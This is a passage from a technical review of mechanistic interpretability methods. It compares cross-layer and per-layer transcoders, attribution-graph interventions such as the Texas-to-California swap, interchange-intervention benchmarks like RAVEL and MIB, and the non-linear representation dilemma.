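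Per-layer transcoders also matched every activation on every input, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Of the two kinds of transcoder, only the per-layer kind has the right mechanism.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each CLT feature is

tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where c is a constant, a is the feature's activation and W is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has ‖W‖ = √2, or about 1.4. Two separate features that write with strength 1 to one layer each have a combined strength of 2. Across 16 layers, the comparison is 4 to 16. The tanh flattens out for large values, which makes extra decoders cheaper still. In a TopK transcoder they are free, because the rule only limits the number of active features.

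A shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, which is the usual argument against such shortcuts. But the toy network has only 16 inputs, so memorizing them takes few features. The team acknowledges that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger models, which could force a CLT to learn the real steps.

They suggest several remedies, including adding up the decoder strengths layer by layer, so that 16 decoders would incur a penalty of 16, and letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a comment on an online version of the work, one reader reported that the first remedy made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers in CLTs for the Qwen 3 models. The trial was informal, but it gives some reason to doubt that this part of the penalty is the main cause.

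### Which swaps reveal the missing step

To expose the shortcut, we have to change the intermediate values without changing the inputs. In the base run, a and c are true and b and d are false, so e, g and i are all 1. In the source run, a and b are both true, so e and f are both 0. If we copy e and f from the source run into the base run, the network computes i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The one-step graph has no arrow from e or f to i, so i stays 1 in the graph.

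There are 16 × 16 = 256 base–source pairs. The IIAs for a correct two-step account and for the one-step account are:

| What we swap | Two-step account | One-step account |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary inputs) | 100% | 100% |
| All transcoder features in the first layer | 100% | 100% |
| e and f | 100% | 75% |
| e, f, g and h | 100% | 62.5% |

The one-step account passes the second test because its features write e, f, g and h as well as i. When we give the network all the features from a source, its real second layer receives the source's intermediate values and computes the source's answer, as the graph predicts. Researchers who swapped only the features in their graph would miss this error.

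The scores in the last two rows are high for an account that is missing a step. Many of its predictions are right by luck because i is 0 on most inputs. The one-step account scores 0% on the pairs where the two accounts disagree.

Small changes to the inputs don't reveal the problem either. Near the base above, the real network and the one-step account both reduce to i = a − b + c − d − 3. Comparing slopes from the inputs to the answer would expose the datapoint feature, but here the slopes are the same for the network and the one-step account.

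### Is faithfulness just good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

One reader asked the team to find inputs on which the CLT and the network give very different outputs, and suggested using values other than 1 and −1. This reader thinks unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Our handwritten shortcut fails on some unfamiliar inputs. With a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network has e = 2 and outputs 1, but all four shortcut features are off, so their sum is 0. The shortcut matches the network on others, such as a = 1.5, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, where both give 1.5. A test on unfamiliar inputs can therefore catch the error or miss it, depending on which inputs we choose.

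Georg Lange, one of the researchers on the work, replied that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but that this isn't enough. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. They would give the same answer on every input, but their circuits would be different. Lange therefore considers faithfulness a stronger claim than good generalization. The reader declined to argue about definitions and repeated that only wrong predictions about behaviour matter.

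Causal abstraction is closer to Lange's position, because the commuting condition covers changes to internal variables. In the swap above, a and b differ while e and f are both 0, a state that no ordinary input produces. An interchange intervention therefore also tests behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but it creates them inside the network instead of at its input. The two multiplying models would respond differently if we replaced a partial result in each. That difference matters if we want to edit one step of the computation, or to check that a model works through a problem instead of recalling the answer, but we could ignore it if we only wanted to predict the model's answers.

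Another reader objected that a single layer can compute the toy function, so a one-layer description might be good enough. Lange answered that no one-layer CLT can be faithful to a circuit with two separate steps, even with perfect reconstruction, because a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

In a real language model, nobody knows the true steps in advance, so the evidence is weaker. The team first checked whether CLTs shift activity towards early layers, as expected from the incentive. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2-small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer on each token. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers at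 every layer.

They then built graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. In the per-layer graphs, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

A CLT that worked as intended would also move activity towards early layers. Models often keep the same concept active over many layers, and cross-layer features are meant to represent it once, at the start. The team acknowledges that a feature that really persists through ten layers can look identical to a shortcut past nine of them.

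*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. In both, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to be less similar to any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. The paper calls this a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature could also differ from every single neuron because it correctly describes several neurons working together.

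The team's most specific comparison concerns the MIT licence, which appears in a great deal of code. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The graphs from the two kinds of transcoder show different mechanisms for this prediction. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes words related to selling, and another detects a list of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they give "sell" a probability of nearly 100%, with a few memorized connections also contributing. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are nearly always active, which looks like pure memorization.

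To check the verb features, the team had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features fired where expected on 11 of the verb prompts and on none of the controls. Steering them against their usual direction changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This is evidence that the verb features do something in the model, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on them here, since steering can change an output through a direction the model doesn't normally use. The team acknowledges that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

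An interchange intervention could help decide between the two graphs. The base would be the licence, and the source would be a similar text whose verbs end in "-ing". We would copy the verb features' values from the source to the base at the word "or" and leave everything earlier unchanged. The per-layer graph predicts a shift from "sell" towards "selling". The CLT graph has no variable for these features, so it predicts no change.

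### Copenhagen and Denmark

The Copenhagen prompt from the last section could have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduces this path to features in the first layer. The shortening seems useful here. The residual stream tends to grow through the layers, so a model may have to keep amplifying old information to stop newer information from drowning it out. Showing each amplification separately makes the graph longer without adding a new idea. A long chain is also fragile, because researchers can't trace it back past a link the transcoder misses.

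But the shortening also hides how the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this happens in the underlying model.

To tell amplification from a separate step, the workshop paper suggests testing whether an early layer writes in a different direction from a later one, and whether the behaviour survives if we break the connection between them. The behaviour survives if the layers are just adding to the same concept, because each can do its part without the others, but not if a later layer transforms what an earlier one wrote.

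For the Copenhagen prompt, we could use "Zagreb:Croatia::Oslo:" as the source. At a middle layer, we would replace the Denmark features' contribution with that of the country features in the Oslo run, leave the Copenhagen features alone, and let all later layers respond normally. Ameisen and colleagues' usual patching method would be unsuitable because it could suppress the response we want to see. If the later Copenhagen features weaken, the exchange is real and the CLT graph is missing it. If they stay the same, the per-layer graph contains a loop that the model doesn't use.

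## Which tests have traced circuits and sparse features been put through?

Researchers have tested attribution graphs mainly by turning features down or up and checking whether the model responds as the graph predicts. An interchange intervention is a stricter test. The new value must come unchanged from another input, researchers must repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs, and the high-level model must predict the resulting output each time. Most tests of graphs fail to meet at least one of these requirements. The closest is a set of 2,450 swaps between US states, but its developers tuned each swap until it worked or they ran out of options. Researchers have run proper interchange tests on sparse autoencoder features in benchmarks, where the features did no better than plain neurons.

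### How constrained patching works

Researchers test a graph by changing its features and observing the effect on the underlying model. Because that model doesn't contain the features, they run the transcoder to get a feature's activation, change that number, and adjust the real MLP outputs by the amount the change would contribute through the feature's decoder vectors. A cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs, and Ameisen and colleagues handle this with a procedure they call constrained patching.

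Suppose a feature in layer 1 has an activation of 2 and adds that amount, in some direction, to the MLP outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3. To multiply the feature by −1, researchers change its activation from 2 to −2, which lowers each contribution by 4. They choose a range of layers, say 1 and 2, subtract 4 from the recorded MLP outputs there, and hold the outputs at their new values. From layer 3 onwards the model runs normally, so the real third MLP computes its own response to the changed input. If the feature's contribution to layer 3 describes something the model really does, that response should fall too, but the procedure doesn't force it to.

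Holding the outputs fixed prevents double-counting of the feature's effect, but the MLPs inside the range then can't respond to anything. A feature that reads from the stream inside the range receives exactly the direct effect that its edge in the graph describes, so the experiment is guaranteed to agree with the graph there. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range after each change. This captures indirect effects, but it requires repeated encoding and decoding, and the errors can cascade.

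The choice of layer range affects the result. In one of their graphs, "Analytics" features influence the answer through other features in layer 13 and later. Those later features can respond if the range ends before layer 13, but the fixed outputs block their response if the range runs past them. For each group of features, the team tried different end layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer.

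### Inhibiting groups of features

In the basic experiment, Ameisen and colleagues multiply every feature in a supernode by −1 and measure the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Inhibiting the features for a word weakened the features for that word's initial. Inhibiting the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, which is consistent with the graph.

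A similar test used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In the graph, one path from "sport" and another from the name both lead to "basketball". Inhibiting the group of features on either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group. The smaller effect is more informative, because many kinds of damage make an answer less likely, but fewer leave a particular group of features nearly untouched.

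The best-known case is the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. Its attribution graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that work out the approximate size. When the team inhibited the features for numbers ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which is the right size for the original sum but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The team advises taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

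Nobody could have predicted the 98 from the graph beforehand. The graph implies that the last-digit path should weaken, but not which digit should replace the 5. An interchange intervention would replace the "ends in 6" features with those from a source such as 39 + 59, and the predicted answer would then be 98 because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Inhibition has the same weakness in the maximum network. At (5, 3), multiplying D by −1 sets it to −2, and the output falls from 5 to 1. Under the switch model, the output should also fall, from x1 = 5 to x2 = 3. If any fall counts as success, the experiment supports the wrong account as well as the right one. If we instead copy in D = 1 from the source (5, 4), the network outputs 4 but the switch model outputs 5.

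The team acknowledges that its validation is "very coarse". They usually perturb several features at once, check only the direction of the effects, and choose the perturbation strength by experiment. In the acronym prompt, inhibiting the "say _A" supernode at −1 barely changed the answer, but inhibiting it at −5 did change it. That supernode has one feature while "say D_" has six, so a weak effect at −1 doesn't necessarily mean the graph is wrong. But if researchers can raise the strength until they see an effect, a null result at low strength no longer counts against the graph.

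### Testing many effects at once

Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on hand-picked groups. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They then compared the size of each change with the influence the graph assigns to that pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean both measures ranked the pairs in the same order.

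This is fairly good evidence that graphs pick out the connections that matter, but weaker evidence about what those connections do. Both quantities are unsigned, so a graph that showed every excitation as an inhibition would score the same, as would one whose effects were all ten times too large. The method also guarantees some of the agreement, because the team patched each feature over its own layer and the next two. Some of the later features were therefore inside the patched range, where the direct effects have to match.

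In another experiment, the researchers make the same small change at one token position in the local replacement model and in the underlying model, with attention frozen in both, and compare how the activations at each later layer differ from the original run. Apart from the frozen attention, this test has the form of the commuting condition, because it applies one intervention to both models and compares more than their final outputs.

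One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these figures are what we would expect if the change in the replacement model was about the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction.

Over more layers, the direction got gradually worse, and the size could be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did worse on size and slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the model's activations better. So better reconstruction didn't make the replacement model respond to changes more like the real one, which is what the toy models of unfaithfulness would lead us to expect. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction. Their error was smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster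 after that.

Ameisen and colleagues note that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. A plausible explanation is that the case studies use a weaker test. A supernode experiment succeeds if the right groups of features move in the right direction at the best choice of layer, and a replacement model can pass that test while getting most individual magnitudes wrong.

For these changes, the team used random directions, the directions that features read, and changes to earlier features. They consider the last the most similar to what the model normally encounters. None of the changes used values copied from another prompt.

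### Swapping Texas for California

Swapping Texas for California comes much closer to an interchange intervention. Before the swap, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

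They then swapped in the California features from the Oakland prompt, which led Haiku to answer "Sacramento", and repeated this with features for other places. Features for places that weren't US states had to be stronger to change the answer. The team thinks this may be because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

This test uses the same measure of success as causal abstraction. According to the two-step account, Haiku finds the state and then looks up its capital, so changing the state to California must produce "Sacramento", an answer that is hard to get by accident. The intervention differs from an interchange, though, because Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Texas features below zero and chose the strength of the California features themselves.

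Another experiment in the same paper shows how much intervention strength can matter. Haiku completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The team replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. This is good evidence that the features are general. But the team set the synonym features to 6 times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the swap began to work only at about 4 times. An interchange intervention uses the source value unscaled, so on these features it would have failed in every language.

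Ameisen and colleagues suspect that features often play the role shown in the graph but capture the mechanism incompletely. If the "synonym" features carry only a quarter of the model's signal for that concept, multiplying them by 4 makes up for the missing part. But a large enough intervention can also change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. We can't tell from the experiment alone which happened.

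Lindsey and colleagues also ran a feature swap that avoids the weakness of the 36 + 59 experiment. They found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active on some academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publishing around 1960, so the model can work out the volume's year by addition. Haiku predicted 1995. The team replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", which should change the last digit from 5 to 8, and Haiku predicted 1998. The expected change was specified before the result was known, and the feature acted as expected in a context quite unlike the sums used to identify it.

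The team used rhyming poems to measure how often such interventions work. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the planned rhyme word can become active at the end of the first line. The team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This tests a definite prediction on many prompts, but it only shows that the features can determine the ending. It doesn't test where the planned word came from.

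*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for an explanation. The effects are real, because researchers read them from Haiku's own output, but the paper cautions that the features they manipulated belong to the transcoder. It concludes that intervening in the original model reduces this problem without removing it.

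### Swaps between all 50 states

The Dallas experiment used one base prompt, so it doesn't show how often such swaps succeed. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested this on a smaller open model, Gemma 2 2B. For each of the 50 states, they made a graph for "the capital of the state containing" followed by a city in that state. They then ran a few related prompts for each graph, checked which words each feature responded to, and used fixed rules to group the features into named supernodes.

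They then tried to swap each state for every other state, for a total of 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. For each pair, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for the new one. They counted a swap as a success if the model's continuation contained the first part of the name of the new state's capital. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention respond to the changes, so the test could fail in ways that a test with frozen attention can't.

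| Task | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features, spread over the same layers. The last column uses the features with the highest influence scores in the graph, up to the same total influence. The labelled groups did far better on the state task, so the labels carry information that influence scores don't. Texas is the only state whose graph people annotated. For swaps into Texas, the automatic groups succeeded from 40 of the 49 other states and the human groups from 38.

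These percentages aren't interchange-intervention accuracies, because an interchange test would fix the feature groups and the swap strength in advance. Each graph has three groups of labelled features, for the city, the state and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of these groups for each pair and kept the best. If a swap failed at the default strength, they searched for a strength that worked. The successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. The random sets also got a search over strengths, with the best of three sets counting, so the search alone can't explain the gap between 72.8% and 0.7%. But it makes 72.8% an upper estimate of what one fixed procedure would achieve.

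The choice of feature group also affects what we can conclude from a successful swap. If we swap only the state features and the model names the new capital, then it must look up the capital from the state, as the two-step account claims. Swapping only the "say Austin" features directly makes the model say "Austin", so success there is not evidence about the earlier steps. Birardi and Paulo report that the state and capital groups were the most effective. The overall success rate combines both kinds of evidence.

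Some swaps may fail because the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, rather than because the graph is wrong. Swaps into Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska almost never worked, and Birardi and Paulo suggest that this is because the model gives those states' capitals a low probability even without any intervention.

Their random controls also help in interpreting the inhibition experiments. In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they almost never produced the new answer. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a graph is right, and the appearance of a particular new answer is much stronger evidence.

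Birardi and Paulo use Geiger and colleagues' scale of three levels of causal claim and place their results at the first two. They don't claim to have identified the model's latent variables.

### Testing paths, suppressors and look-alike features

Other work from 2026 tests more specific parts of graphs. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen study prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to output "accountant". In their graphs for the Qwen-3 models, features for the planned word feed into features for producing "a" or "an", which promote the article.

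They identified the planning features with a fixed rule instead of picking them by hand. When the correct article was "an", setting these features to zero on prompts the model got right made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 on prompts it got wrong made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models tend to choose by default. Amplifying random features didn't help.

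This leaves open whether the path through the "a/an" features matters, because the feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features hurt as often as it helped, so the intermediate step in the graph seems to be real. This experiment tests a claim about an indirect path, which constrained patching can't confirm automatically. To turn it into an interchange test, we would copy the planning features from a prompt whose answer takes "a" and check that the model switches from "an" to "a".

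Mazur and colleagues tested two groups of features in image generators, separately and together. A graph for a "cat" feature included a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative arrows, which suggests that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this with 36 images generated from prompts about dogs, and the judges didn't know which intervention had produced each image.

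- Inverting the suppressor alone never produced a cat.
- Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 images but produced a cat in only one.
- Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of the images.

Testing one group at a time would have shown no role for the suppressor. Mazur and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect because the joint experiment used different strengths from the separate ones.

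They also compared ways of choosing features. Their model tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for a white one. To correct such errors, they suppressed a feature for red along with three others, on 8 prompts with 30 images each. When they took the three others from the attribution graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour. When they instead chose the features most often active together with the red feature, which requires no graph, the figure was 76.7%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The graph's main contribution was precision, since its features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, against 21.7% for the other method. They applied the features from a single graph unchanged to all the prompts, which is some evidence that the graph generalises, but they multiplied the features by −80, which is very far from any natural value.

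Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used attribution graphs to find a small set of features in the last layers that encode the output language. They could change the language of the model's answer by suppressing one language's features and substituting another's. Like the "say Austin" swap, this intervention acts close to the output, so it shows more about how the model chooses its words than about how it arrived at their meaning.

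All these tests depend on the labels that people or programs give to features, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that these labels can mislead. When the model is asked for the colour of grass, two features activate that both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other does nothing. The second feature's strongest connections lead to features about hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

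The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when inhibited. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, with a score of 0 if it always put the right feature first and 0.5 for random guessing. Given the texts that most strongly activate each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes brought the score to 0.446, and adding both those words and the later features that each feature connects to brought it to 0.355.

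These are small, preliminary results. They suggest that we can learn something about a feature's effects from the connections in a replacement model that we can't learn from the feature's label, but that even with both we often can't predict which of several similar features the model relies on. If so, researchers who group features into a supernode by label alone will sometimes include features that do nothing on the prompt they are studying.

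The following table compares the main tests with an interchange intervention.

| Test | What changes | Where the new value comes from | Prompts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition (Ameisen and colleagues) | A supernode | −1 times its own value, or more | One per graph | Expected groups and answer weaken |
| Removal (Ameisen and colleagues) | Each feature in turn | Zero | 20 | Sizes of effects rank as in the graph |
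| Place swap (Lindsey and colleagues) | Two supernodes | Another prompt, at a chosen strength | One base, several sources | The predicted capital |
| State swaps (Birardi and Paulo) | One to three pairs of supernodes | Another prompt, at the best strength found | 2,450 pairs | The predicted capital |
| Planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | Planning features | Zero, or 5 times their own value | Sets of similar prompts | Probability of the right article |
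| Colour (Mazur and colleagues) | Four features | −80 times their own value | 8, with 30 images each | Requested colour, judged blind |
| Interchange intervention | The group that stands for one variable | Another prompt, unchanged | Many pairs | The high-level model's output |

### Sparse features on interchange benchmarks

Most evaluations of sparse features don't involve interventions, and they can be easy to pass. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade evidence about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the model to a causal explanation. They cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations therefore can't show that the network uses those features.

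Interchange benchmarks ask more directly whether a set of features carries a particular variable. Suppose we want to swap only the features in a set S. If z_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its decoder vector, the new hidden vector on base b with source s is

h_new = h_b + Σ_{i in S} (z_i(s) − z_i(b)) · d_i

The swap sets each chosen feature to its value on the source input and leaves everything else as it was on the base input, including the dictionary's reconstruction error. The swap has no adjustable strength, so it would correspond to a strength of 1 in the experiments with "synonym" features.

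The benchmark RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests facts about entities. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), it has five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, with four to six attributes each. A city's attributes include its country, continent and language. Researchers first discard facts that the model doesn't reliably know, which avoids the problem Birardi and Paulo had with Nevada.

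RAVEL then averages two scores. Suppose the base is Paris, the source is Tokyo, and we swap the features for "country". The cause score measures whether the model now answers "Japan" when asked for the country, and the isolation score measures whether it still answers "French" when asked for the language. Changing nothing gives a cause score of 0% and an isolation score of 100%, for an average of 50%. Replacing the whole vector tends to do the reverse, so it also averages about 50%. A method can do much better only if it separates the country from the other attributes.

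Published swaps on attribution graphs mostly test cause. Replacing Haiku's Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento", which shows that the features affect which capital it names. To test isolation, we would also have to ask Haiku about something the swap shouldn't affect.

Researchers still have to decide which features belong in S. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a common procedure, which is to learn a mask that selects a small set of features on training examples and then measure how well swapping only those features works. The same procedure can select neurons, which allows a fair comparison between features and neurons. DAS has an advantage over both because it learns a rotation of the layer for the variable in question, so it can create a direction for that variable instead of choosing from a fixed list.

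Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) compared sparse autoencoders with neurons and DAS on GPT-2 small, using RAVEL's questions about cities. For four public sets of sparse autoencoders, they learned masks meant to change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answer about the continent, or the reverse. The sparse autoencoders struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

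The following year, Mueller and colleagues published *MIB*, a benchmark that covers several tasks and larger models and includes questions from RAVEL. They also found that DAS performed best and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating causal variables. The comparison with neurons is discouraging for sparse features, since researchers train dictionaries because neurons seem to be the wrong units. The comparison with DAS matters less because DAS, unlike a dictionary, learns from the high-level model's answers.

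The benchmark has since become a shared standard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition where each entry consisted of a trained map from activations to features, a map back, and a list of the features that hold the variable. The organizers scored each entry by its average interchange-intervention accuracy over several datasets and layers. One variable was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, the kind of step that researchers might want to confirm in a traced circuit.

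*From Directions to Regions* splits a model's activations into regions, each with its own local directions, without specifying which variables to look for. With a mask to select from the resulting features, the method consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on *MIB*'s questions about entities and multiple-choice answers, and it was often competitive with supervised ones. So when a dictionary does poorly, the cause may be the kind of dictionary rather than unsupervised learning in itself.

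All these results concern features that describe a layer's activations. Attribution graphs use transcoder features, which describe an MLP's output and could behave differently under a swap. Copying one layer's transcoder features replaces only that MLP's contribution and leaves in place whatever the attention heads and earlier layers have already written about the same variable. This may partly explain why graph experiments need such high intervention strengths.

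One experiment with transcoders suggests another reason. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to find the features that control a translation task in Gemma 2 2B, the model that Birardi and Paulo later used. With per-layer transcoders, it found causal groups for only seven words, and its final accuracy was 27%. On some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active features did not change the model's output. The paper attributes this at least partly to information in the transcoders' reconstruction error. That information stays at its base value when researchers swap features, so the model can still give its original answer.

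## Is interchange-intervention accuracy the right standard?

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is a good standard for rejecting attribution graphs, but a high score is weaker evidence that a graph is correct. A hypothesis can pass because the alignment performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network, or because the swap acts through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Several incompatible hypotheses can also pass. Some researchers add that the test requires a hypothesis, while people trace graphs to find one. Swaps that act through normally unused pathways are the most serious problem for attribution graphs, because researchers often push features far beyond their natural values.

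### Matching any network to any algorithm

An alignment can include a function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates before the swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any reversible function φ. The swap then becomes

h_new = φ⁻¹( the part of φ(h_b) outside the chosen coordinates, the part of φ(h_s) inside them )

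where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. They prove that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives every interchange intervention the result that the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
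- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own group.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second one, if we ignore rounding.

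We can build such a φ by hand for the switch model, the wrong account of the maximum network. Suppose the network also carries x1 forward without using it, so its hidden state is (x1, x2, D) and its output is still x2 + D. Ignoring ties, let φ map this state to x1, x2 and S, where S is "yes" if D = x1 − x2 and "no" if D = 0. The inverse of φ sets D to x1 − x2 if S is "yes" and to 0 if S is "no".

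With (2, 4) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, S is "yes" on the source. The reverse translation therefore sets the base's D to 2 − 4 = −2, and the network outputs 4 − 2 = 2, as the switch model predicts. The network's output matches the prediction on every pair, so a false account gets an IIA of 100%. But the subtraction 2 − 4 takes place inside φ. The network never computes it, and a ReLU can't output −2.

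This doesn't work on the original maximum network, which loses x1 whenever x2 is larger. The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 3) both produce the hidden state x2 = 3, D = 0. After a swap to "yes", the switch model would output 1 for the first input and 2 for the second, but no function of the hidden state can give different outputs for the two. This is why the theorem assumes that layers keep all the information about the input.

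Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such functions. They trained reversible neural networks as φ on the equality task from the original DAS experiments. The IIA of the two-equality account dropped in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with the nonlinear ones. The nonlinear maps also gave an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

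They then turned to language models and the indirect object identification task. Each sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just before saying whom John gave something to. The model should continue with "Mary". The hypothesis has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Of the Pythia models they tested, with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the hypothesis had perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave almost perfect IIA at every step they checked, starting with the first.

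### Why restricting the alignment helps

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which is enough to reject the switch model in our example. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden state, so after a linear swap the output is the sum of a term that depends on the base and a term that depends on the source. Replacing a "no" source with a "yes" source must then change the output by the same amount for every base. The switch model predicts a change of −2 for the base (1, 3) and +2 for the base (3, 1).

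But a linear map is only appropriate if the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, so a linear search could reject a correct hypothesis. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Without an assumption about how networks store information, we have no principled way to decide how complex φ may be.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments give some support to the linear restriction. During training, the IIA of linear maps followed the model's task accuracy more closely than the IIA of nonlinear maps. But they say they can't turn this into a formal argument, and even linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy. They also found that φ failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data, so part of the problem is ordinary overfitting. They advise deciding case by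 case. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps for this reason.

This objection is much weaker against attribution graphs than against DAS. A graph's alignment comes from a transcoder, which researchers train to reproduce the MLPs' outputs before anyone has a hypothesis about a particular prompt. The transcoder may learn the wrong mechanism, but nobody has adjusted it to make the hypothesis pass.

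The problem also arises, in a milder form, when researchers choose features, layers and strengths by checking which ones make a swap succeed, as Birardi and Paulo did in their swaps between US states. But their search was tiny compared with training a neural network as φ, and random features almost never succeeded even with a search over strengths.

### Swaps that act through an unused pathway

A linear swap can still succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons:

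h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
output = 2·h2 + h3

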